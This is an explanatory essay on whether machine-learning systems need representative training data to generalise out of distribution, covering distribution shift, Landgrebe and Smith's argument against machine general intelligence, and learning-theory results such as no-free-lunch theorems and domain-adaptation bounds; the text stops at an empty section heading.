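# Whether learned systems need representative training data to generalise out of distribution

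## What does it mean for training data to be representative?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of the successful programs are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has produced image classifiers, translation systems and the language models behind today's chatbots.

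Researchers have long disagreed about how well a neural network can handle cases unlike its training examples. Some critics of deep learning hold that a network works only if its training data are representative of the situations where it will be used. They add that an open-ended world has no fixed set of situations to sample, and conclude that no system could learn general intelligence from data. People use "representative" in at least three senses, and the argument is much stronger in some of them than in others, so we need to distinguish these senses before we can check it.

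### Training error and deployment error

Suppose a network is trained to classify patients as "ill" or "healthy" from their measurements. Its training data are pairs of measurements x and correct answers y, called labels. A loss function assigns a number to each answer, in the simplest case 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training needs a smoother loss, which also reflects how close the network's output was to the correct answer. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch. After many rounds, the average loss over the training examples is usually small. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and it is commonly known as the training error.

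A low training error is worth little by itself, since a lookup table would have none. What counts is the loss on cases still to come, and to talk about those one needs the notion of a distribution: the probabilities with which the possible inputs, and their correct outputs, occur in a given setting. Call the distribution behind the training examples P. Call the deployment distribution, that of the cases the system meets in use, Q. The risk of a network under either one is its average loss over the cases that distribution produces, and with the 0-or-1 loss this is simply the long-run error rate. For a network f, a loss l and n training examples:

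```
empirical risk   R_emp(f) = (1/n) · Σ l(f(x_i), y_i)
risk under P     R_P(f)   = expected l(f(x), y) for (x, y) from P
risk under Q     R_Q(f)   = expected l(f(x), y) for (x, y) from Q
```

The usual guarantee links the first line to the second. As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the sample grows, so a network that minimises the one comes close to minimising the other, provided that training and test data share a distribution. (Strictly, this takes more than the law of large numbers, because training chose the network for its success on those very examples. Learning theory has separate bounds for that.)

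This reasoning does not cover the deployment distribution, Q. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the shared distribution as a contract that deployment often breaks. It writes the result as R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f), where Δ is the change in risk when the distribution changes from P to Q. The equation only defines Δ, which can be negative if the deployment cases are easier. But it does show where the guarantee stops, since the classical results control the gap between R_emp and R_P and do not control Δ.

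Researchers usually test a system by shuffling their data, training on one part and testing on the rest, so the training and test data come from the same distribution, P. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers on how language-processing systems generalise, and they describe how quickly scores on such random splits rose. On GLUE, a suite of language tasks released in 2018, the best results rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 within a year. Over the same period, other researchers kept finding that models with excellent scores failed when the text came from another genre or combined familiar words in new ways. These findings are compatible because a random split is a good measure of risk under P, but not of risk under a different distribution.

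### How distributions change

A distribution over inputs and answers can be written as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how probable each answer is given that input. Textbooks classify changes in this distribution by what stays the same.

In covariate shift the inputs change and the right answer to any given input does not. The example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, is a network that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. In label shift the proportions of the answers change, while the inputs that go with each answer stay as they were. Flu produces the same symptoms in January and in July, but far fewer of the coughing patients in July have it, and a network that learned from winter records will diagnose it too often. Concept shift is a change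 in the right answer itself: the same can of fizzy drink is a "soda" in one part of the United States and a "pop" in another. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what most others call concept shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and praise for mascara.)

Real changes are rarely of just one type, and sometimes using the network causes them. Dive into Deep Learning describes an imaginary lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers, and who starts lending on that basis. Soon everyone applies in Oxfords. The inputs have changed, and shoes no longer predict repayment.

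Learning from past data is hopeless if anything may change. Suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight while the pictures stayed the same. Nobody could detect the swap by inspecting the pictures. Any guarantee about performance on the test distribution Q must therefore assume something about what Q has in common with the training distribution P, and calling training data "representative" makes an assumption of this kind.

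### Three senses of the word

The word "representative" has no single meaning in statistics. In 1979 Kruskal and Mosteller identified six uses of "representative sample", one of which was an unsupported claim of quality. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, applied that list to recent AI research. They think the most important distinction is between a sample that is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, and a sample that covers the population, with every group present in some proportion. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets in a dedicated track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference, 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to the miniature (a paper could appeal to both), while ten asserted without explanation that their data were representative.

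A machine-learning researcher who calls training data "representative" probably means that it has good coverage. Specialists in safety certification tend to mean that its proportions match the population's. The definition in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) requires key characteristics to appear in similar proportion to the population, which nobody can demonstrate where the population's distribution is unknown. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) also documents a looser use of "representative" to mean roughly "real-world".

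Three terms are useful in the dispute about generalisation. Matched data are training data from the deployment distribution, as in the miniature. Covering data include every kind of case that occurs in deployment, perhaps in different proportions. Technically, the support of P (the set of inputs with non-zero probability under P) contains the support of Q. Data with shared structure lack some kinds of deployment case, but follow the same rules or consist of the same parts as the deployment data. For example, somebody who understands "red cup" and "blue plate" will understand "red plate" the first time they hear it. Researchers who study compositional generalisation, the handling of new combinations of familiar parts, expect the same of a model that has really learned how a language builds its phrases.

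Data can cover every kind of case without matching the population, and a sample that matches the population can still miss some kinds. If one patient in 10,000 has a rare condition, a random sample of 10,000 patients from that population has a better than one-in-three chance of including nobody with it. Coverage also depends on how finely cases are divided into kinds. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which was feasible for only one attribute at a time because the combinations of attributes had too few pictures. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million combinations. If the division is fine enough, no dataset covers every kind, and every network that works at all relies on some structure that its examples share with the cases between them.

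Shared structure in the world does not help if the model learns something else. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. The data did not match the future patients, or even cover them, since healthy older men were missing. The data arguably did have shared structure, because the disease presumably leaves the same traces in the blood of anyone who has it. But an easier rule was available, and nothing in the data counted against it.

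### A clinic with more children

Suppose a diagnostic network errs on 2% of adults and 20% of children, and adults make up 90% of the cases in its training data. Its error rate on that population is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. At a clinic where half the patients are children, its error rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. The network's parameters are unchanged and it is no worse with any individual patient, so the whole difference of 7.2 percentage points comes from the mix of adults and children.

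Reweighting can correct for this. The developers multiply the loss on each case by the ratio of its probability in the clinic to its probability in the training population, which is 0.5/0.9 (about 0.56) for an adult and 0.5/0.1 (5) for a child. The weighted average over test cases from the old population is 11%, so they can estimate the clinic's error rate before installing the network. They need no diagnoses from the clinic, only its proportion of children and the assumption that those children resemble the ones in the data. They can also retrain with the weights, so that a mistake on a child counts nine times as much as a mistake on an adult. That may lower the 20% error rate if the network had been fitting adults at the expense of children. But reweighting adds no information. In a set of 1,000 cases, 100 children would carry half the total weight, and conclusions about children would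 still be only as reliable as a sample of 100 allows.

If the training data contains no children, the ratio for a child becomes 0.5/0, and no weighting of the adults can make up for the missing children. The error rate on the training population falls from the earlier 3.8% to 2%, but the error rate in the clinic is 1% plus half the error rate on children. That puts it between 1% and 51%, and the training data cannot narrow the range. Zhao proves more generally that when deployment includes cases that had zero probability in training, no learner that relies on the training source alone can guarantee a low error unless something constrains the right answers for those cases. Training methods that minimise the error on the worst-served group don't help, because an absent group has no measured error to minimise.

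Suppose a network trained only on adult X-rays looks for fractures at a clinic that also treats children. If a broken arm looks much the same at nine as at thirty-nine, the network might err on 3% of children, and the clinic would see an overall error rate of 2.5%. But children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage near the ends, which show up as dark lines that an inexperienced reader can mistake for a break. The network might therefore report fractures in a great many healthy children. The adult data are identical in both cases, so only knowledge of anatomy from outside the training set gives any reason to expect one result or the other.

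### Necessary for a guarantee, necessary for success

Whether representative data are necessary depends on which sense of "representative" is meant. Matched data are not necessary even for a guarantee, since the reweighted clinic has one, given enough children in the data and a correct ratio. Covering data are necessary for any guarantee that rests on the data alone. Whether they are also necessary for success is an empirical question, and a network with a 3% error on children it never trained on would be a counterexample. It is hard to deny that the training data must share some structure with the cases met in use, since a right answer would otherwise be a coincidence. But a defender of deep learning can accept this, and a critic can explain away any counterexample by finding, after the fact, some structure that the data shared. An argument against learned general intelligence has to show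 that at least covering data are necessary for success, not only for guarantees.

A guarantee has to hold for every problem that fits its premises, while success depends only on the problem the system actually faces. Dive into Deep Learning allows that under a shift "we get lucky and the models work". Another possible explanation is that the network learned a real regularity that nobody had stated as a premise. The absence of a theorem does not show which explanation is right. Matched data make the test score a fair estimate of performance in use, but they do not ensure that the score is good. A network trained on the clinic's own patients could still be wrong about a fifth of the children.

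### Knowing what a model has not seen

To test whether a model can succeed only when its training data cover the test cases, an experimenter needs cases that are out of distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a distribution other than the training one. For this test, the training data must also contain nothing of their kind. An experimenter can easily show an eleventh animal to a classifier trained on ten, but finding such cases is very hard for a model trained on much of the internet, partly because developers seldom publish the training data. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that training and test data differ. They place in it several tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models whose training sets were not public. Zhao calls the usual training mixture "opaque and uncontrolled" and concludes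 that a model can look robust merely because the test resembles something in the mixture.

Open training data would not settle the matter, because the datasets are so large. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), Meta's first Llama model trained on about one trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and the Llama 4 family on up to 40 trillion. Searching such a corpus for exact copies of a test question is feasible, but a paraphrase can reveal the answer just as well. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded equivalents of test questions. The best single standard filter caught at most 6.5% of those they found.

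A further conceptual difficulty is that whether data is redundant or novel may depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* presents evidence that two documents that look different can provide the same training signal to a sufficiently capable model, so what counts as a duplicate depends on the model as well as the text. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, rests on the similar view that open-world training data makes the boundary between in and out of distribution "ill-defined", and that a dataset is OOD only relative to a particular model. A set of images that fairly tests one model on novel data may therefore not do so for its successor.

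Some researchers avoid these problems by building a model whose whole training history they know. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the experimenters trained a small language model from scratch, character by character, on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4. They then chose a share of the words in the test stories and put one typing error in each. GPT-4 hardly ever misspells, so the errors should be entirely new to the model, and the experimenters can control the size of the shift by changing the share of misspelled words. The claim that the errors are new still depends on an expectation about GPT-4's spelling, but that expectation is much safer than any that outsiders can form about a commercial chatbot. The drawback is that the model was trained only on children's stories.

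## Why do some hold that learned systems cannot do without representative data?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have argued since 2019 that no computer will ever have general intelligence. Their main argument is that the human brain is too complex for anyone to model mathematically. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first edition 2022), they also make an argument that does not depend on that one: neural networks cannot model human dialogue or ethics because nobody can collect representative samples to train them on. Their reason, which Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) quotes from page 233, is that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

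The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A neural network is a statistical model that a training program has fitted to a sample.
2. Such a model is reliable only where the sample is adequate, meaning large enough and similar enough to the cases the model will meet.
3. Conversation and social life keep producing new behaviour, so there is no distribution from which anyone could draw an adequate sample of them.
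4. General intelligence requires mastery of conversation.

It follows that no network trained this way can have general intelligence. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, points out that the remark about the missing distribution applies only to statistical machine learning. Ruling out general intelligence in programs that reason with hand-written rules requires a separate argument, which Landgrebe and Smith also try to give.

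### A model fitted to a sample

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, use a spam filter as their example. The filter is trained on emails paired with a person's decisions to move them to the spam folder or leave them alone. Training produces a huge equation that relates the emails to the decisions. They say deep networks are just a special case of regression, the statistical technique of fitting a curve to data.

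This is mostly right as a description of how engineers build these systems, but two qualifications affect the rest of the argument. The word "sample" only loosely fits a language model's training text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the text as independent draws from an unknown "true law", but concedes that this is a rough idealisation. Engineers join the articles of an encyclopedia into one long stream and cut it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. Blocks from the same article depend on each other, and the cuts fall in arbitrary places. Nobody drew this text from a well-defined distribution, yet the models still work to the extent that they do.

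The other qualification is that "fitted to a sample" describes where a network's parameters came from but doesn't specify what the network computes with them. A network trained on addition might have memorised common sums or learned a procedure for carrying digits. Both would be statistical models fitted to a sample, but they would behave very differently on longer numbers.

A system that learned from something other than a fixed sample would be an exception to the premise. Landgrebe and Smith accept that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, works for games. They deny that it could work for conversation, because a machine cannot score a conversation as won or lost.

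### Reliability and similarity

Landgrebe and Smith say that a trained model is "narrowly tied" to its training data and that, if it is applied to data from another distribution, "it will compute undesired outputs". Read literally, this is too strong, since a spam filter will not stop working merely because an office starts to receive more spam. A changed distribution can remove the guarantee that a model will perform well, but whether the model then fails is an empirical question.

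Landgrebe and Smith draw their evidence from the systems of the time. Networks that process sequences had done well at forecasting road traffic, solar power and electricity consumption. They attribute these successes to the data, which, unlike human dialogue, are repetitive, come with long historical records, and have few dimensions and little variance. They also report that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, answered only 4.1% of questions correctly in a test with items like "Largest state in the US by land mass?". In later work they add the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which they describe as excellent on relatives of known proteins and weaker on proteins from unfamiliar families.

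The protein example is the most relevant, since it compares one system's performance on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of cases. GPT-2's score shows that it was bad at trivia, but not that unrepresentative data were the reason. Later models can name the largest state, but this does not refute the premise, because their training data contain many more facts about states. A network would refute the premise by doing about as well on a kind of case missing from its training data as on familiar kinds.

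### Mary and Jack

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the unpredictability of dialogue with an imaginary conversation. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can understand only by thinking back to the third. It reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, and he answers with that in mind, so his answer surprises her even though it makes perfect sense to him. Landgrebe and Smith call such an utterance "erratic" and compare it to the fission of an atomic nucleus in radioactive decay, an event that nothing in the preceding step explains.

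Part of their complaint is technical. Many older sequence models make the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, and Jack's leap back to the third round violates it. But GPT-2 and its successors compute each next word from all the preceding text that fits into their input, so they can still use the third round when they reach the seventh. They have no access to Jack's private memory, but neither does Mary, and she can still talk with him.

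The comparison with radioactive decay counts against the conclusion. Nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay, but physicists know the distribution of decay times very well, and the same paper elsewhere lists decay over time among the processes that equations describe successfully. Individually unpredictable events can therefore have a distribution that is easy to sample.

A huge number of possibilities rules out a lookup table, but it rules out learning only if the possibilities have no regularities that a much smaller sample would reveal. Replying to critics in 2024, Landgrebe and Smith observed that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, and inferred that the training material for them cannot exist. A pack of cards also has far more orderings than there are stars in the galaxy, about 8 × 10^67, and players will never see more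 than a tiny fraction of them. Yet after a few hundred deals, anyone can estimate how often a five-card hand contains a pair.

The distribution would be "missing" because it keeps changing. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader of that blog, quotes the book's explanation that new behaviour can emerge at every stage, so that examples come "from a constantly changing, evasive distribution". If P_t is the distribution of conversations in year t, developers can train on text from P_1 up to P_T, but people will use the model in year T+1. Strictly speaking, every year has a distribution, but it changes while somebody samples it, so any guarantee needs an assumption about how P_t can change.

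The premise that conversation has no usable distribution is mainly an empirical claim about people, although Landgrebe and Smith present the limits of machine learning as mathematical. One could test it by training a model on text up to a certain date and measuring its errors on conversations from each later month. If the errors grew quickly and were concentrated in new kinds of exchange, that would support Landgrebe and Smith. If they hardly grew, conversation would be easier to model than they think. Their case rests on examples, such as a robot police officer who has to find the right first words at a traffic accident, rather than on such measurements.

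People's experience of conversation is also finite, and the conversations they will have next year come from the same changing distribution, which raises the question of how they manage. Landgrebe and Smith reply that people interpret what they hear in the light of their own intentions, bodies and life histories, which machines lack. They may be right, but their argument then depends mainly on the claim that data cannot supply whatever people have, and much less on the lack of a stable distribution.

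Landgrebe and Smith argue that a recording of a dialogue contains what the speakers said but not how each of them interpreted it. Since every reply depends on an interpretation of the previous remark, the data omit part of what produces the dialogue, and more data of the same kind would omit it too. This is a more serious difficulty than the number of possible conversations. But text does contain some evidence of how people interpret each other. People answer what they think was meant and argue about misunderstandings, and novelists report their characters' private thoughts. How much a model can learn from this evidence is an empirical question. In 2023, the Astral Codex Ten reviewer thought that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress on semantics, but left open whether they would manage pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on context and is often unspoken. If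 a model trained only on text grasped such meanings as well as people do in freshly recorded conversations, that would be strong evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

### Using one sense of "representative" throughout

The argument relies on the claims that reliability requires an adequate sample and that conversation does not permit one. It is valid only if "adequate sample" means the same thing in both. The table covers each of the three senses of "representative".

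| Sense of "representative" | Does success require such data? | Is it impossible to get them for conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched data | No: a network can work well on a changed mix of familiar cases | Yes, in practice, since the deployment conversations lie in the future |
| Covering data | Disputed, and open to experiment | Depends on how finely one divides conversations into kinds |
| Data with shared structure | Almost certainly | Landgrebe and Smith show this only if the lack of recorded interpretations is fatal |

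The argument succeeds only if the answer is "yes" in both the middle and right-hand columns of the same row. A "yes" for shared structure in the middle column and another for matched data in the right-hand column are not enough, because they come from different rows. The argument is most likely to succeed in the row for covering data.

Landgrebe and Smith reasonably doubt that the available data cover ordinary conversation, since YouTube interviews are highly stylised and recordings from Siri and Alexa only show how people talk to machines. Tone of voice, facial expression and posture can each change the meaning of a sentence, and every particular combination is rare. But the parts of a rare combination can be common, and a network capable of compositional generalisation would not need to have seen the combination itself. Counting combinations cannot show whether networks have this ability.

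The premise that general intelligence requires mastery of conversation is a claim about what should count as general intelligence, and it does not rely on any sense of "representative". Landgrebe and Smith grant that a program could book a haircut, but their standard for mastery is higher. The machine must be able to hold spoken conversations of any length, see the other person, and never make that person take the special care that people take with machines. A system that did most of the intellectual work people do but was tiresome to talk to would challenge this premise, because many people would call it generally intelligent and Landgrebe and Smith could not.

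### Language models and the contents of their training data

ChatGPT did not change Landgrebe and Smith's minds. In their 2024 reply they classed it as narrow AI, like a translation program, arguing that general intelligence has to cope with novel situations, while ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material. They added that its repertoire is very large because the material is enormous, but that the material is still finite. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument of the first and extends it to large language models.

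The claim about ChatGPT is hard to test until someone defines the "contents" of the training material. If they are topics, they cover nearly every prompt a person could think of, so the restriction excludes almost nothing. If they are particular questions and answers, the claim is much stronger, and a correct answer to a question that doesn't closely resemble any in the data would refute it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, maintain their central argument and respond to the rapid rise in language models' test scores. They cite evidence that prominent benchmarks are contaminated, meaning that test items were in the training data, and badly constructed, and that developers optimise for the score. Where a benchmark has these faults, its scores are no longer evidence that a model generalises, but the faults don't show that the model is unable to. Each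 benchmark needs to be examined separately.

### Marcus and Chollet

Two other well-known critics accept much of this without concluding that general intelligence is impossible for machines. One is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers from only even examples, which all end in 0. Given 1111, the network typically output 1110, because training had adjusted the connections to each output digit separately and the last digit had always been 0. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy. In the terms used above, the data had shared structure but did not cover numbers ending in 1, and this network needed that coverage to copy them correctly.

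Landgrebe and Smith cite Marcus's 2018 critique of deep learning as a sign that people had overestimated the technology. Marcus proposes a different remedy from theirs, which is to combine networks with symbolic programs. These apply explicit rules to variables and so work the same way whether a number ends in 0 or 1. In June 2025, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he repeated that networks generalise within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it. A month later he argued that the newest models owed part of their success to symbolic tools such as code interpreters, and took this as support for his approach. His claim is thus an empirical one about a type of architecture, and evidence against it would be a network that generalised outside its training data without such tools.

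In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, distinguished skill from intelligence. He defined skill as how well a system does a task, which developers can raise as far as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, measured roughly by comparing how far it had to generalise with how much prior knowledge and experience it started from. A chess program with superhuman skill may score close to zero on this measure. To test for intelligence in this sense, he published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

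Landgrebe and Smith regard Chollet as a near ally because he argued in an essay against a runaway "intelligence explosion" and said that human intelligence depends on innate dispositions, a body and a society. Chollet agrees with them that a system will face tasks that neither it nor its developers foresaw. But he sees this as a reason to build systems that learn new tasks from a few examples, and in 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to attempt this by combining deep learning with a search over possible programs.

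Chollet also used to say that language models mostly retrieve and reapply patterns stored during training. But in December 2024, after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, though he did not consider it generally intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith could hardly revise their view in this way, because they treat every trained network as one fixed equation tied to its sample. Chollet's measure instead assesses each system separately, by how many examples it needs to learn a task that its developers did not prepare it for.

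## What does learning theory prove about a changed distribution?

Landgrebe and Smith regard the limits of machine learning as mathematical. Learning theorists have proved several related results, but these concern what anyone can guarantee about kinds of case missing from the training data, not whether networks must fail on them. How far each result supports the critics depends on what it assumes.

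### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute, proved the first no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six kinds and has to predict the other two. Whatever the first six were like, there are four possibilities for the last two. A learner that predicts "not tasty" for both fares like this:

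| What the two unseen bowls are really like | Error on them |
|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0% |
| Only the first is tasty | 50% |
| Only the second is tasty | 50% |
| Both are tasty | 100% |

The average is 50%. A learner that predicted differently would get the same four scores in a different order. If the four possibilities are equally likely, every method has an expected error of 50% on the unseen bowls, including one that predicts the opposite of what the data suggest. The same is true of a person who goes by intuition, because the calculation depends only on the predictions.

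This result depends on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, someone who has tasted six bad bowls has learned nothing about the seventh. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier critique that called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also warns against reading the theorems as support for the assumption. He argues that a method does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems that actually occur, and that nobody can establish this alignment without assuming something about the world. Even choosing between methods by testing them on held-out data has no formal justification without such an assumption, although he finds it hard to imagine a scientist preferring the method with the worst test results.

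Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker version that needs no probabilities over possible worlds. In this version, every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that does not come from the data.

Neither version involves a changed distribution. The six bowls could be a random sample from the same kitchen as the other two. So if the theorem showed that networks must fail on unfamiliar kinds of case, it would also show that they must fail on new cases of familiar kinds, which is false, since spam filters catch new spam. Learners need a helpful bias in both situations, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the bias stops helping outside the training distribution.

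The bias usually proposed as helpful is a preference for simple rules. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a learner with this preference does well on sufficiently simple problems, but only if the training data are "broad enough", which a random selection almost always is. This supports the critics, since a preference for simplicity does not make up for a badly skewed set of examples.

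### An upper limit on the error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a model can do after a change of distribution. They call the training distribution the source and the deployment distribution the target. For any model h:

```
target error of h  ≤  source error of h  +  ½ · d  +  λ
```

One example is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then has to work for a new user. The source error is the filter's error rate on the existing users' email.

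The second term contains d, a distance between the two distributions of inputs. Any two models that the training program could choose will disagree about some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new mail. The distance d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions, across all pairs of models. A difference between the old and new mail therefore counts only if it can affect how often some pair of models disagrees.

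The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the set achieves.

Suppose the filter is wrong about 5% of the old mail, and the rate at which any two models disagree differs by at most 15 percentage points between the old and new mail. Suppose also that the best joint model is wrong about 1% of each kind of mail, so λ is 0.02. The filter's error on the new user's mail is then at most 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.22.

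The proof, with these numbers, starts from the old mail, where the filter misclassifies 5% and the joint model 1%, so they disagree on at most 6%. By the definition of the distance, they disagree on at most 6% + 15% = 21% of the new mail. The joint model misclassifies 1% of the new mail, so the filter misclassifies at most 22%.

Engineers can estimate the distance from unlabelled mail by training a classifier to tell old mail from new. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the distance. But nobody can calculate λ without labels for the new mail, so in practice engineers assume that it is small, which here means that users broadly agree about what spam is. Some engineers try to reduce the distance by training a network to discard information about which distribution its inputs came from. Zhao warns that this can increase λ, because the right answers may depend on the discarded information.

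The bound is an upper limit on the error. If half the distance were 0.95 instead of 0.15, the three terms would add up to 1.02. No model can have an error above 100%, so the bound would guarantee nothing, but the filter might still work perfectly well. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then tested on photographs where that pixel is yellow. The distance can be as large as possible, because two models that differ only in how they treat a yellow top-left pixel agree about every old photograph and can disagree about every new one. Yet nobody seriously expects the network to fail. According to Aaronson and colleagues, the distance is hardly ever as small as the bound needs in the cases people care about.

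### Two worlds with the same training data

A cleverer method might manage with weaker assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined learners that have labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. They considered three assumptions:

- covariate shift, under which the right answer to any given input stays the same;
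- a small distance between the input distributions;
- a small λ, so that some single model does well on both distributions.

The bound shows that the second and third assumptions together are enough for a guarantee. Researchers invoke covariate shift most often, but Ben-David and colleagues proved that it cannot replace either of the other two. If covariate shift is combined with only one of them, then for every learner and any amount of data, there is a way to label the target cases that gives the learner at least an even chance of getting half or more of them wrong.

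One of their constructions can be pictured as a long street. The training examples are the odd-numbered houses, all labelled 0, and the deployment cases are the even-numbered houses. Each available model outputs 1 for every house before some point on the street and 0 for every house after it. Any stretch of the street contains nearly the same share of the odd houses as of the even ones, so the distance between the training and deployment distributions is tiny. The even houses are all labelled 0 in one possible world and all labelled 1 in another. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no house's label changes between training and deployment. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answers, and its error rates on the even houses add up to 100%. It must therefore be wrong about at least half of the even houses in one of the worlds.

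Only the assumption of a small λ excludes the second world, where no single cut-off suits both sides of the street. In the other theorem, λ is small but the distance between the two distributions can be large. The deployment cases come from a region that holds only a small share of the training data. However the cases in that region are labelled, some model would do well on both distributions, but the learner cannot tell which one.

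Each of these proofs pairs two possible worlds, with a success in one and a failure in the other. In the first world of the street example, a model that answers 0 everywhere is right about every even house without having seen one. The theorems rule out a guarantee of success in both worlds, but they don't show which world is the real one.

The difficulty remains even with coverage in the strictest technical sense. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving every missing point a tiny probability in the training distribution would not change what their examples demonstrate. The even houses would then belong to its support, but a sample of ordinary size would still hardly ever include one.

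### Importance weighting and the price of coverage

The reweighting that corrected for the clinic with more children is a case of importance weighting. With P for the training distribution and Q for deployment, as before, the general rule is:

```
w(x)      = Q(x) / P(x)
R_Q(f)    = expected w(x) · l(f(x), y)  for (x, y) from P
```

This works because multiplying P(x) by w(x) gives Q(x), so every input counts as often as it would in deployment. The method assumes covariate shift, which means the labelling rule must be the same in both distributions. It also needs the support of Q to lie inside the support of P, and Ben-David and colleagues note that researchers commonly add this condition to covariate shift. This second condition requires the training data to cover the inputs that occur in deployment, and the training data without any children did not meet it.

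Aaronson and colleagues measure how well training data covers deployment. They take every set of cases that makes up more than some negligible share of deployment, and divide its share of the training distribution by its share of deployment. The lowest of these ratios indicates how rarely a serious weakness could have shown up in training. For a learner that makes no mistakes on its training examples, the number of examples that suffices for a guarantee is roughly proportional to one divided by that ratio. If children are 10% of the training population and 50% of the clinic's, the ratio is 0.2 and the learner needs about five times as many examples as it would with matched data. If one training case in 10,000 is a child, it needs about 5,000 times as many. If the training population includes no children, the ratio is zero and no number of examples is enough for a guarantee.

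The other condition, a constant labelling rule, is easy to overlook. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate its importance with inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1. Setting their adjustable width to 0.1, the training inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, and their labels are 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The models are again cut-offs that answer 1 below some point and 0 above it. Ordinary training chooses a cut-off at 0.7, which is wrong only about the top tenth of the range. The deployment inputs all lie in that top tenth. Reweighting therefore ignores everything below 0.9, finds that the remaining training labels are all 1, and moves the cut-off to the top. The result depends on the deployment labels, which the learner never sees:

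| | Deployment labels are all 1 | Deployment labels are all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance between the inputs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deployment error after ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Deployment error after reweighting | 0% | 100% |

In the left-hand column, the labelling rule stays constant and reweighting makes a useless model useful. Reweighting ruins a perfect model in the right-hand column because the right answers in the top tenth have changed. The distance is the same in both columns, which confirms that a large distance does not predict failure. The data cover the deployment inputs in both cases, so coverage is not enough unless the labelling rule also stays constant.

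Even when both conditions hold, someone still has to know the ratio. It is easy to calculate for two age groups, but photographs and emails rarely repeat exactly, so simple counting doesn't work for them. Zhao says that estimating the ratio for such complicated inputs is itself an OOD problem.

### Covering only the features that matter

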